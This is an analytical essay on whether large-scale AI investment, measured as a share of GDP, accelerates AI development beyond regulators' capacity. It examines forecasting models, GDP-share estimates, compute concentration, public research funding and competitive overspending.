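# How large-scale AI investment affects the pace of AI development and regulators' capacity to manage it

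## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI investment is the money that companies and governments spend on the chips, data centers, power equipment and research needed to build artificial intelligence. In the United States, this spending has reached a few percent of GDP, and a handful of firms account for most of it. People often argue from these facts that investment on this scale drives AI forward faster than regulators can manage.

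People usually make the argument loosely. Written out, it has five premises:

1. AI investment is very large relative to economic output.
2. The investment concentrates resources, such as chips, electricity and skilled staff, in AI development.
3. That concentration makes AI development faster.
4. Regulatory capacity (a regulator's practical ability to learn what is happening, judge it and act in time) grows more slowly than AI develops.
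5. The investment itself widens the gap between the two.

Premise 5 is a claim about the net effect of investment, and it could fail even if the other four premises hold. If investment sped up AI and left regulators unchanged, the gap would widen, and premise 5 would follow from premises 3 and 4. But spending this heavy may well change regulators too. It could pay for lobbying and draw away regulators' experts, or legislators alarmed by it could raise regulators' budgets.

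The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. A food inspectorate can keep food safe without growing as fast as the food industry, as long as it is big enough for the job. Getting from "grows more slowly" to "cannot manage" requires the extra assumption that the regulators' job gets bigger as AI speeds up. That seems plausible, since new models can do things that no regulator has had to judge before.

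### GDP, investment and compute

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods and services count, so that the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted twice. In GDP statistics, investment means spending on things that stay useful for years, such as buildings, machines and software. A chip company that builds a factory is investing in this sense, but someone who buys the company's shares is not. Firms record much the same spending in their accounts as capital expenditure, or capex. The AI investment share is a year's spending on AI divided by that year's GDP, for one country or for the world.

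Much of the capex goes into data centers, which are buildings full of computers and the power, cooling and cabling equipment that keeps them working. Data centers built for AI hold large numbers of specialized chips that do enormous amounts of simple arithmetic. Compute is the amount of this arithmetic that a developer has available or uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

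A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. To train the model, the developer feeds in text or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Running the model means applying the trained parameters to a user's question.

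Training and running a model both need compute because every calculation uses the model's parameters. Cotra (2020) estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that each parameter in a simple network requires about one multiplication and one addition per pass. A model with 100 billion parameters would then need around 200 billion operations to produce one word or piece of a word. Training repeats these passes over a huge body of data and needs further arithmetic to work out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

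A developer pays a large cost once to train each model, while the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. Many of the same chips can be used for both. This matters for premise 2 because we can't tell from the price of a data center whether its owner will use it to build a better model or to serve more customers with the current one.

### Forecasts that priced AI as a share of output

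Two forecasting reports from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, did much to establish the practice of measuring AI spending against national output and treating that spending as a driver of progress.

Ajeya Cotra circulated the earlier one in July 2020 as a work in progress. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI" (the TAI of her title), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points. Her median for the brain-based estimates varied by a factor of about ten million, from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of behavior the model had to complete before it got useful feedback. She then projected when that much compute would become affordable. Epoch AI, a research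 institute that tracks AI trends, lists three factors in this projection: better algorithms, cheaper compute and a growing willingness to spend.

To estimate willingness to spend, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this amount would double about every two years until it levelled off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based the ceiling on two government megaprojects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which suggested that a state could spend around 0.75% of GDP for about four years. She thought transformative AI would be worth more than either, so she rounded up to 1% for five years, or a total of 5% of one year's GDP. If a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run would cost 1% of one year's GDP.

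Later work also measured AI spending against GDP. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* followed Cotra in treating $233 billion, about 1% of United States GDP in 2021, as an important threshold for the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* again used the shares of GDP that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program took at their peaks to size a hypothetical government program.

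Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy turned the same ingredients into an economic model. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His central quantity is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

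Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson then splits the last factor again:

dollars spent on the largest run = dollars spent on FLOP worldwide × fraction of the world's FLOP that goes to that run

This separates how much the world spends from the fraction that goes to one place, which is close to the distinction between premise 1 and premise 2. In a simple version of the model, where AI does not yet help with research, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year for as long as developers can keep raising that fraction. Once they can't, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year.

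Spending in the model also drives progress by funding research. From historical data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The equivalent figure for software is about 1.25 doublings, though he is massively uncertain about the historical record there. He lets spending on the largest training run rise to around 1% of *world* GDP, a higher ceiling than Cotra's, but in most of his simulations AI can do all cognitive work before spending reaches that level.

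Cotra's median date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, and Davidson's was 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that the first no longer seems plausible and that even the second feels late. It cites a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Davidson's inputs against later data and projections from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on willingness to spend and the price of compute, but they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting an improvement of about 30% a year when the later figure was about 200%. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

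So two careful forecasters predicted spending roughly correctly and still underestimated the yearly gain by a factor of three. This makes it hard to infer the pace of AI directly from the investment share. It doesn't refute premise 3, since research on algorithms also costs money, but it does mean that data-center spending is a poor guide on its own.

The reports fall short of the five-premise argument in other ways. Their 1% ceilings apply to a single training run, whereas the AI investment share covers all spending on AI, so a country could spend 2% of its GDP on AI without any run coming near Cotra's limit. They also don't explain the spending. Davidson's report lists this as a limitation, since it does not model anyone's incentives to invest, and he calls his own assumptions about how investment grows "hacky". He also leaves out the possibility that people make an unusually large effort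 to slow AI down out of caution about catastrophe, so regulators play no part in his forecast.

Investment and AI progress may also drive each other. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic impact attracts more investment, and the investment pays for better AI. If that is right, a chart of spending and capability rising together cannot show how much of the rise in capability was caused by the spending.

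### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The worry about regulators is older than the forecasts and isn't specific to AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid harm from a technology, people have to know that it does harm and be able to change it. While the technology is young, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. And "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). Writers now call this Collingridge's dilemma, though the paper that quotes the passage argues that it isn't a dilemma.

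The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a technology gets harder to control over time because groups form around it that have an interest in its continuing. Data centers are a likely example, since a rule that leaves one idle would hurt its owners, its lenders and the town that taxes it. If so, heavy investment could make regulation harder even without speeding up AI, because it creates those interests earlier. This would support premise 5 without relying on premise 3.

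But investment that spreads AI quickly also speeds up learning about its harms, because that knowledge comes largely from experience. Whether regulators are better or worse off depends on whether the evidence arrives before vested interests become entrenched, and Collingridge's reasoning alone doesn't settle that for any given technology.

The pacing problem is the claim that legal oversight is falling behind technology. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) examine it at book length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that technology is developing at an accelerating pace while legal oversight is if anything slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, regulation often ossified and courts notoriously slow. As a result, he argues,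 some problems fall under increasingly outdated rules and others get no meaningful oversight at all.

The two ideas call for different remedies, though people often conflate them. A regulator with twice the staff and faster procedures would shrink Marchant's gap but still face Collingridge's difficulty, because no number of staff can supply evidence about harms that have not yet appeared.

Marchant's claim is stronger than premise 4, which requires only that regulators improve more slowly than AI does. His claim also covers emerging technologies in general, not just AI, and he made it more than a decade before AI spending reached its present size. If he was right, some of the gap would exist however little anyone invested in AI, and that part is not evidence for premise 5.

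### Pace of development and speed of adoption

"AI is moving fast" can refer to the pace of development or to adoption. The pace of development is how much the capabilities of the best systems improve per year. Adoption is how fast firms, governments and individuals start using AI, including models that are no longer the best. A developer can keep a far better model in its laboratory for months while nothing changes for anyone outside, and an old model can keep spreading through hospitals and banks long after the best systems have stopped improving.

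Davidson similarly distinguishes the takeoff speed of AI's capabilities from that of its impact. In the report hosted by Coefficient Giving, he expects impact to rise more slowly overall, because human caution and other frictions delay deployment. But competition could shorten the delays in strategically important fields, and AI well above human ability might remove them altogether, so that most of the impact arrives quite suddenly.

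Premise 1 covers spending on both training models and running them. Premise 2 is true only to the extent that the resources go into development rather than serving customers. Premise 3 concerns only the pace of development, so it would be false if a boom increased the adoption of existing models without advancing the frontier.

In premise 4, the kind of pace that matters depends on the regulator. An agency that approves medical software has to keep up mainly with adoption, because its workload comes from the products that companies bring to market. A body that looks for dangerous capabilities in unreleased models has to keep up with development, and it may have only the months between one model and the next to do so. The same number of staff could be enough for the medical agency and far too few for the other body. Premise 5 has the same ambiguity, so evidence that investment has left one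 kind of regulator behind doesn't automatically apply to the other.

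## Measuring AI investment as a share of output

Published estimates of AI investment in the United States in 2025 and 2026 range from about 1.4% of GDP to more than 5%. The lower figure, for 2025, comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. It covers the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the few firms that own the largest cloud data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle).

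The higher figure, 5.6% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, comes from the Dutch bank ING, which counts all investment in data centers, computers and software. Press summaries have repeated it, including Portfolio's Hungarian article *Ez most a húsz legnagyobb kérdés 2027-re, melyekre mindenki keresi a választ* (2026), which credits it to ING's list of twenty questions for 2027.

Most of the gap comes from what each analyst chose to count, though rapid growth in AI spending between the two dates explains part of it.

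### Whose spending counts, and on what

Hyperscaler capex is the usual starting point, but it covers more than AI. Amazon's, for example, includes warehouses as well as data centers. The bank UBS estimates that AI-related capex at the major technology companies will exceed $600 billion in 2026 (The Tribune, *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*, 2026). Analysts expect the hyperscalers' total capex to be about $800 billion that year. If the two figures cover roughly the same firms, up to about a quarter of the total is unrelated to AI.

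Hyperscaler capex also omits a lot of AI investment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points to spending by private companies and by companies outside the United States, including those in Asia. To correct for both problems, the bank's economists subtract the hyperscalers' 2022 capex from the current level, on the view that nearly all of the increase since then has gone to AI. They then add all the capex of the main private AI companies, and whatever other AI-exposed companies spend above their own 2022 levels. The total is about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. The economists acknowledge that some of these assumptions are hard to verify, so they checked the result against the profits of companies exposed to the buildout, and against government investment and trade data. Both checks gave nearly the same total.

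National statistics cover every firm but have no category for AI. The broadest approach is to count everything that might be related to it. *Nearly all US growth in 2025 tied to AI* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman put investment in information-processing equipment and software at 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025. The equipment category includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers (Knightley, 2026, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth*).

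Software distorts the figure even more. Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, puts combined investment in data centers, computers and software at just over $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of GDP. More than $750 billion of that is software. A growing part of the software spending is AI work, but companies were investing heavily in software long before the AI boom.

ING's 5.6% nominally covers the same three categories as the 3.5% in Apricitas. United States GDP is about $32 trillion, so the difference is roughly $700 billion a year, more than Goldman Sachs' estimate of all AI investment in the country in 2026. A few quarters of growth can't plausibly explain that. ING probably counted all information-processing equipment, including photocopiers. Knightley, who writes for ING, included all of it in the broadest of his measures in August 2026, though he prefers a narrower one.

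Official statistics may also miss some AI spending. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues the statistics probably don't fully capture investment by the five companies behind most of the data-center boom, and Apricitas says they have trouble accounting for computer parts.

### Where the money goes

American hyperscalers also build data centers abroad, so dividing their total capex by United States GDP overstates investment in the country. Goldman Sachs used the locations of announced projects to estimate that $581 billion of the $1 trillion in worldwide AI investment in 2026 will go to the United States. The usual hyperscaler total of $794 billion is about $200 billion more than that domestic estimate and about $200 billion less than the worldwide figure.

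Much of the money spent inside the United States also buys foreign goods. When a company imports a server, statisticians add its price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Most computers in American data centers come from abroad, mainly from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. According to Knightley, imports of technology goods tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, and the trade deficit in computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose from $20 billion a month to more than $40 billion.

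This greatly affects estimates of AI's contribution to economic growth. Knightley finds that investment in computers and software accounted for 44% of GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but only 36% after subtracting net imports. Apricitas finds a much smaller contribution for the third quarter of 2025, with AI investment net of imports adding 0.3 percentage points to a 4.4% growth rate. These are shares of GDP growth, so we can't compare them directly with shares of GDP.

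The gross figure is better for premises 2 and 3, because an imported chip can train a model as well as a domestic one. The net figure is more useful for judging how much American production depends on the boom, which may matter more to politicians.

### Counting only the spending above trend

Companies would have bought many computers in 2026 even if nobody had invented chatbots. Epoch AI tries to remove that ordinary spending in four steps:

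1. Take private investment in computers and peripherals as a share of GDP, find its trend from 2015 to 2022, and extend the trend to the present. Attribute everything above the trend to AI.
2. Add spending on data center construction, from the Census Bureau's monthly survey.
3. Add an estimate of spending on networking equipment, which the official figures mix with ordinary telecom equipment.
4. Divide the sum by GDP.

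The third step takes the most work. Arista, a maker of network switches, had 19% of the world market for data center Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025, and data centers provided 91% of its switch revenue. Dividing its data center switch revenue by 0.19 gives a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of this, or about $25 billion, is in the United States, and adds an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, the main alternative to Ethernet.

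Most of the uncertainty is in the first step. The method overcounts AI investment if ordinary business computing has also grown faster than its old trend, and undercounts it if companies have cut back on office computers to pay for AI. Epoch AI has some evidence that the attribution is roughly right, because computer investment since mid-2023 has risen closely in line with American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

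Estimates that count only above-trend spending can be very low. The Overshoot calculates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2% to 0.3% larger than if spending on data center construction, computers and communications equipment had kept to its 2011 to 2022 trend. Panday and Gruenwald, in *Data center investment moves macro needle*, use a similar trend but also include power construction, software, and research and development, and they get about 0.5%. Furman's 4% covers almost the same months but counts all the equipment and software that companies bought, not just the spending above trend.

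Goldman Sachs uses a cruder version of the same idea, subtracting the hyperscalers' 2022 capex from their later capex. This assumes that their spending would have stayed flat without AI, so it counts any ordinary growth since 2022 as AI investment.

### The 2026 share under four definitions

Goldman Sachs gives AI investment both in dollars and as a share of GDP, so we can calculate GDP from the two. For the United States, $581 billion ÷ 1.8% is about $32.3 trillion. For the world, $1 trillion ÷ 0.9% is about $111 trillion. Rounding in the published percentages changes the United States results below by no more than about 0.1 percentage points.

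| What the numerator includes | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| All hyperscaler capex | $794bn ÷ $32.3tn = 2.5% | $794bn ÷ $111tn = 0.7% |
| AI-related capex of major technology companies (UBS) | $600bn ÷ $32.3tn = 1.9% | $600bn ÷ $111tn = 0.5% |
| AI investment by all companies, by location (Goldman Sachs) | $581bn ÷ $32.3tn = 1.8% | $1,000bn ÷ $111tn = 0.9% |
| The same, minus the growth in net hardware imports | $341bn ÷ $32.3tn = 1.1% | $1,000bn ÷ $111tn = 0.9% |

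The first two rows divide worldwide spending by United States GDP, as Slok does. The UBS and Goldman Sachs results for the United States are close partly by coincidence. The UBS figure includes data centers abroad and leaves out smaller companies, and these errors roughly cancel.

The last row is the roughest estimate. The monthly trade deficit in Knightley's figures grew by at least $20 billion over two years, or $240 billion at an annual rate, and subtracting that from $581 billion leaves $341 billion. But some of the deficit two years ago was also due to AI. Subtracting the whole deficit, about $480 billion a year, would leave only $101 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. That subtracts too much, because the deficit also includes ordinary office computers. The world total needs no such adjustment, since one country's imports are another's exports.

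AI investment's gross share of output is around 2% in the United States and below 1% worldwide. Premise 1 is much more convincing for the United States than for most other countries. Early in 2026, Apricitas found that computer investment in Canada and the United Kingdom was still below its 2022 highs, and that the European Union and Japan showed no rapid acceleration. Regulators in London or Brussels may have to deal with the products of an investment boom that is barely visible in local investment figures.

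### Forecasts for 2027

The share is higher in all the forecasts for 2027. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to reach 2.5% of GDP in the United States and 1.3% worldwide in 2027, then 2.8% and 1.4% in 2028. Slok uses analysts' consensus forecasts for all hyperscaler capex, which come to 3.1% of United States GDP in 2027 and stay at roughly 3% through 2029.

Some later forecasts are higher. Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs strategists expect hyperscaler capex of $1.2 trillion in 2027, which would be about 3.5% of United States GDP if the economy grows by 5% in dollar terms. UBS expects AI-related capex at the major technology companies to pass $1 trillion. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts the most, more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln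 in 2027*. Four of TrendForce's nine companies are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), so its total should be compared with world GDP instead, of which it would be about 1.3% on the same growth assumption.

Forecasts for 2027 may still be too low. TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for that year from 50% to 60%, and Goldman Sachs strategists consider the consensus too conservative.

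The strategists in Al Bayan nevertheless expect growth in hyperscaler capex to slow, from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. Capex rises as a share of GDP as long as it grows faster than the economy, so even 12% growth would raise that share a little.

### A projection to 2032

The largest widely cited share comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September. Its author, Columbia Business School finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, projects that the American AI buildout will take an average of 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. People sometimes mistake this projection for a measurement of current spending. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026), for example, describes the buildout as *now* having an economic impact of nearly 4% of GDP.

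Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the cost of one campus that draws 200 megawatts of power. The building costs $2.2 billion, the additional power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Five such campuses draw one gigawatt (GW), so a gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion.

He then estimates that developers will complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW afterwards. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* puts current capacity at about 57 GW, so the country would have more than four times as much by 2032. The money divides roughly as follows:

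- capacity completed by 2032: 183 GW × $41 billion = $7.5 trillion
- early spending on projects completed later: about $2.8 trillion
- total for 2025–2032: $10.3 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion a year

The second line is Van Nieuwerburgh's total minus the first line. Without it, the average would be about 2.6% of GDP. In a March 2026 draft, he assumed 200 GW of new capacity, did not add a separate amount for later projects, and got 2.8%. The headline share therefore rose by almost a third between drafts even though the capacity due by 2032 fell.

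The estimate also depends heavily on developers completing their planned projects. The March draft takes its capacity figure from announced and planned developments, and warns that grid connections and permits can take several years. Demand could also fall short. CNA reports his calculation that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return, while OpenAI and Anthropic together take in around $100 billion. Their revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year.

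The average is proportional to the cost per gigawatt, so if that cost fell by 20%, the average would fall from 3.63% to 2.9%. Assumptions about GDP growth affect the average much less. The March draft assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year in dollar terms, and using its implied GDP with the September spending total would give an average of about 3.5%.

The projection is probably too low because it appears to leave out the cost of replacing chips that wear out or become obsolete before 2032. The March total is exactly 200 GW times the cost per gigawatt, so it includes nothing for replacements. If the September total also omits them, actual spending on the same capacity would have to be higher.

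Even so, Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% looks high compared with the shorter-term forecasts. Hyperscaler capex was 1.4% of United States GDP in 2025 and should be about 2.5% in 2026. If it then stays near 3% for three years, as the consensus in Slok implies, spending would have to average more than 5% of GDP in 2030–2032 to reach that figure. This comparison is rough because the two measures cover different companies and places. Still, it seems safest to treat 3.63% as the outcome if most announced projects go ahead, rather than as a central forecast.

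### Railways, telecoms, housing and Apollo

| Investment | Share of GDP | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 6–7% | Peak, 1840s | ING, in Portfolio |
| US railroads | 2.4% | Average, 1865–1890 | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft |
| US telecoms | 1.2% | Peak, 2000 | Slok |
| US telecoms | 0.8% | Average, 1996–2003 | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft |
| US housing | 6.6% | Peak, 2005 | Slok |
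| Apollo program | About 0.75% | About four years around the peak | Cotra |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.4%, then 3.1% | 2025, then forecast for 2027 | Slok |
| US AI buildout | 3.63% | Projected average, 2025–2032 | Van Nieuwerburgh |

The choice of period matters, as the two rows for telecoms show: the peak is one and a half times the average. This choice also helps to explain an apparent disagreement between Goldman Sachs and Van Nieuwerburgh. Goldman Sachs says that AI investment at 2.8% of GDP would be well within the historical range, because investment in earlier general-purpose technologies *peaked* at 2% to 5%. Van Nieuwerburgh says that the AI buildout would be larger than any of the American infrastructure booms he considers, but he compares it with their *averages* over periods of up to 25 years. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the AI boom so far consists of a few years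 of rapid growth and a forecast.

The averages are uncertain. According to CNA, Van Nieuwerburgh had by September lowered his figure for railroads to 2.2% and raised his figure for telecoms to a little over 1%.

Cumulative totals in today's dollars are worse for this purpose because they adjust for inflation but not for how much the economy has grown since the 19th century. IPM puts American railroad investment in that century at $173 billion in today's money, against $10 trillion for data centers. On that measure the AI buildout is nearly 60 times as large, but as a share of GDP it is only about 1.7 times as large, using the September averages.

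Rankings of the railway boom and today's computing boom by share of GDP are unreliable because no government measured GDP in the 1840s. Economic historians have reconstructed it from incomplete records of wages, output and trade. If Britain's true GDP was a fifth larger than their estimate, a railway share calculated as 6.5% would really have been 5.4%, slightly below ING's 5.6% for computing today.

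Slok suggests looking at the change in the share as well as its level. In his figures, hyperscaler capex rises by 2.5 percentage points between 2023 and 2027, compared with 2.2 for housing from the mid-1990s to 2005 and 0.4 for telecoms in the late 1990s. The fastest annual rise is about 0.85 points for AI, 0.5 for housing and about 0.15 for telecoms. On these measures AI is the biggest of the three booms, although more than half of its rise is still a forecast. The speed of the rise may matter more than the level for premise 4, since an agency can adjust its staff and budget to an industry that is large but stable.

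The same share of GDP can buy assets that last for very different lengths of time. ING puts the average life of the chips at three to six years, while railways and communications networks pay for themselves over decades. In Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, about $68 of every $100 goes on computing equipment. If all of that equipment lasts as long as the chips, its owner has to spend between $11 and $23 a year to replace it, compared with $2.50 a year for every $100 spent on a railway that lasts 40 years.

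Because AI chips are replaced sooner than rails, a country that invests 2% of its GDP in AI every year accumulates much less lasting capital than one that invests 2% in railways, and more of its spending goes to replacing existing equipment. But a new chip usually does more calculations per dollar than the one it replaces, so even a constant AI investment share can pay for a growing amount of compute.

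## What the money concentrates, and in whose hands

According to Premise 2, heavy investment concentrates resources in AI development. Resources can be concentrated in a few firms, a few countries, one sector of the economy, or one use. Premise 2 is about concentration in one use, but the evidence people cite for it is usually about firms or countries.

### Firms, countries, sectors and uses

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Both percentages are approximate because the data misses some owners and real performance depends on the task.

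The chips come from even fewer companies. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The big American companies have also spread along the supply chain. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The average listed American giant worked in two of these layers in the early 2000s and now works in three or four.

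The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at 72%, against about 10% for China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

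Frost and colleagues measure the largest AI firms' share of capital spending by all listed non-financial companies. At the end of 2024 the share was 21% in the United States and 26% in South Korea, in both cases about twice the same firms' share of revenue. In China it was only 1%, though that omits ByteDance, which is unlisted. The American figure includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Tesla's car factories, so it overstates AI's share for that year. But it predates most of the boom, and the share is probably higher now.

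Ownership says little about use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need from the hyperscalers. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but they use many of them to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025:

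| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by then, of which around 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The five developers would then have had 38% or 51% of working compute. Epoch AI guesses that they had less than half.

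Much of their compute also goes to inference, or running finished models for users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025. If the other four did the same, frontier R&D took between a fifth and a quarter of the world's working AI compute, much less than the often-quoted 71%.

OpenAI spent a smaller fraction of its compute on R&D in 2025 than in 2024, so serving customers is taking a growing share. This weakens premise 2 but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's total compute rose about 4.5-fold in 2025. Even if the R&D share had fallen from 70% to 50%, the compute available for R&D would have more than tripled.

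### Public research and safety

Governments have little of this compute. Industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Human Progress's summary of an Epoch AI dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers. Public systems are growing more slowly than private ones, at 1.8-fold a year against 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. In May 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Stanford HAI finds that the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, but dozens of modest machines can have less combined computing power than one large private cluster.

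Private investment in AI also far exceeds government spending in the United States. Federal AI grants and contracts came to about $5.9 billion in 2024, while American private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025, a ratio of nearly 50 to 1. Stanford HAI compares the same private figure with $20.4 billion in federal grants and contracts, a ratio of 14 to 1, but that federal total covers twelve years, 2013 to 2024. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same twelve years, though that total leaves out grants and often records a contract's maximum value instead of what the government paid.

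Safety spending is much harder to compare with capability spending. Epoch AI's R&D category covers both, and Stanford HAI breaks federal spending down by agency, which doesn't separate the two. The health department and the National Science Foundation give out most of the grants, and the Department of Defense pays for about three-quarters of the non-grant spending.

Safety spending is hard to measure partly because it overlaps with capability spending. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same staff and chips under either heading. A developer that claims to spend 20% of its R&D budget on safety may be doing no more safety work than one that reports 5%. Capability work probably gets far more money, because a company keeps most of the profit from a better product but shares the benefits of safety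 research with everyone else. However, this is an inference from incentives, which aren't enough to estimate the ratio.

### Why rivals overspend

A company that expects only a few winners has a reason to spend more than it would without rivals. Suppose a new AI service will bring in $100 billion, before the cost of investment, and one company will win all of it. A company with no rival would spend the $10 billion on data centers needed to build the service and keep $90 billion.

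Now add an identical rival. Each company can spend $10 billion or $30 billion, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. Company A can expect to earn the following, in billions of dollars after its own costs:

| | B spends 10 | B spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 10** | 50 − 10 = 40 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| **A spends 30** | 75 − 30 = 45 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

Whatever B does, A gains $5 billion by choosing the larger amount. B is in the same position, so both spend $30 billion and expect to earn $20 billion each, half of what they would earn if both chose the smaller amount. Together they spend $60 billion on a service that needed $10 billion.

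If the companies can choose any amount, each settles on $25 billion. When *n* identical companies compete for a prize *V* on these terms, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Total spending equals half the prize's value with two companies and four-fifths with five.

All the extra spending in this example is waste, because the prize stays at $100 billion however much the companies spend. In reality, some of it would improve the product. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements, models firms competing for a few dominant positions, using inputs from company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that investment is around 1.5 times the level that the technology's benefits to society would justify. Where lower prices attract fewer extra customers, investment reaches about three times that level. A third of the spending would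 be excess on the lower estimate and two-thirds on the higher one.

These estimates depend on a few firms taking most of the market's revenue, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Frost and colleagues cite research suggesting that innovative industries such as AI begin with intense competition and become concentrated as firms drop out. The OECD, however, counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, but finds that the leading firms remain under pressure.

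Waste in this sense can coexist with faster AI. Two companies that build duplicate data centers can both run experiments in them, so a race may use capital badly and still support premise 3. The danger to the pace of AI is a bust. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and borrowing makes the busts worse because bankrupt firms have to sell specialized hardware cheaply. Circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers or suppliers, also means that one firm's failure can bring down others, especially when the network has few members.

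### What AI spending displaces

Crowding out happens when AI takes capital, staff, power or materials that other projects needed, and those projects lose investment as a result. Showing this requires evidence that other projects couldn't get the resources they needed. A large AI share of a resource isn't enough, since supply may have grown to match the demand.

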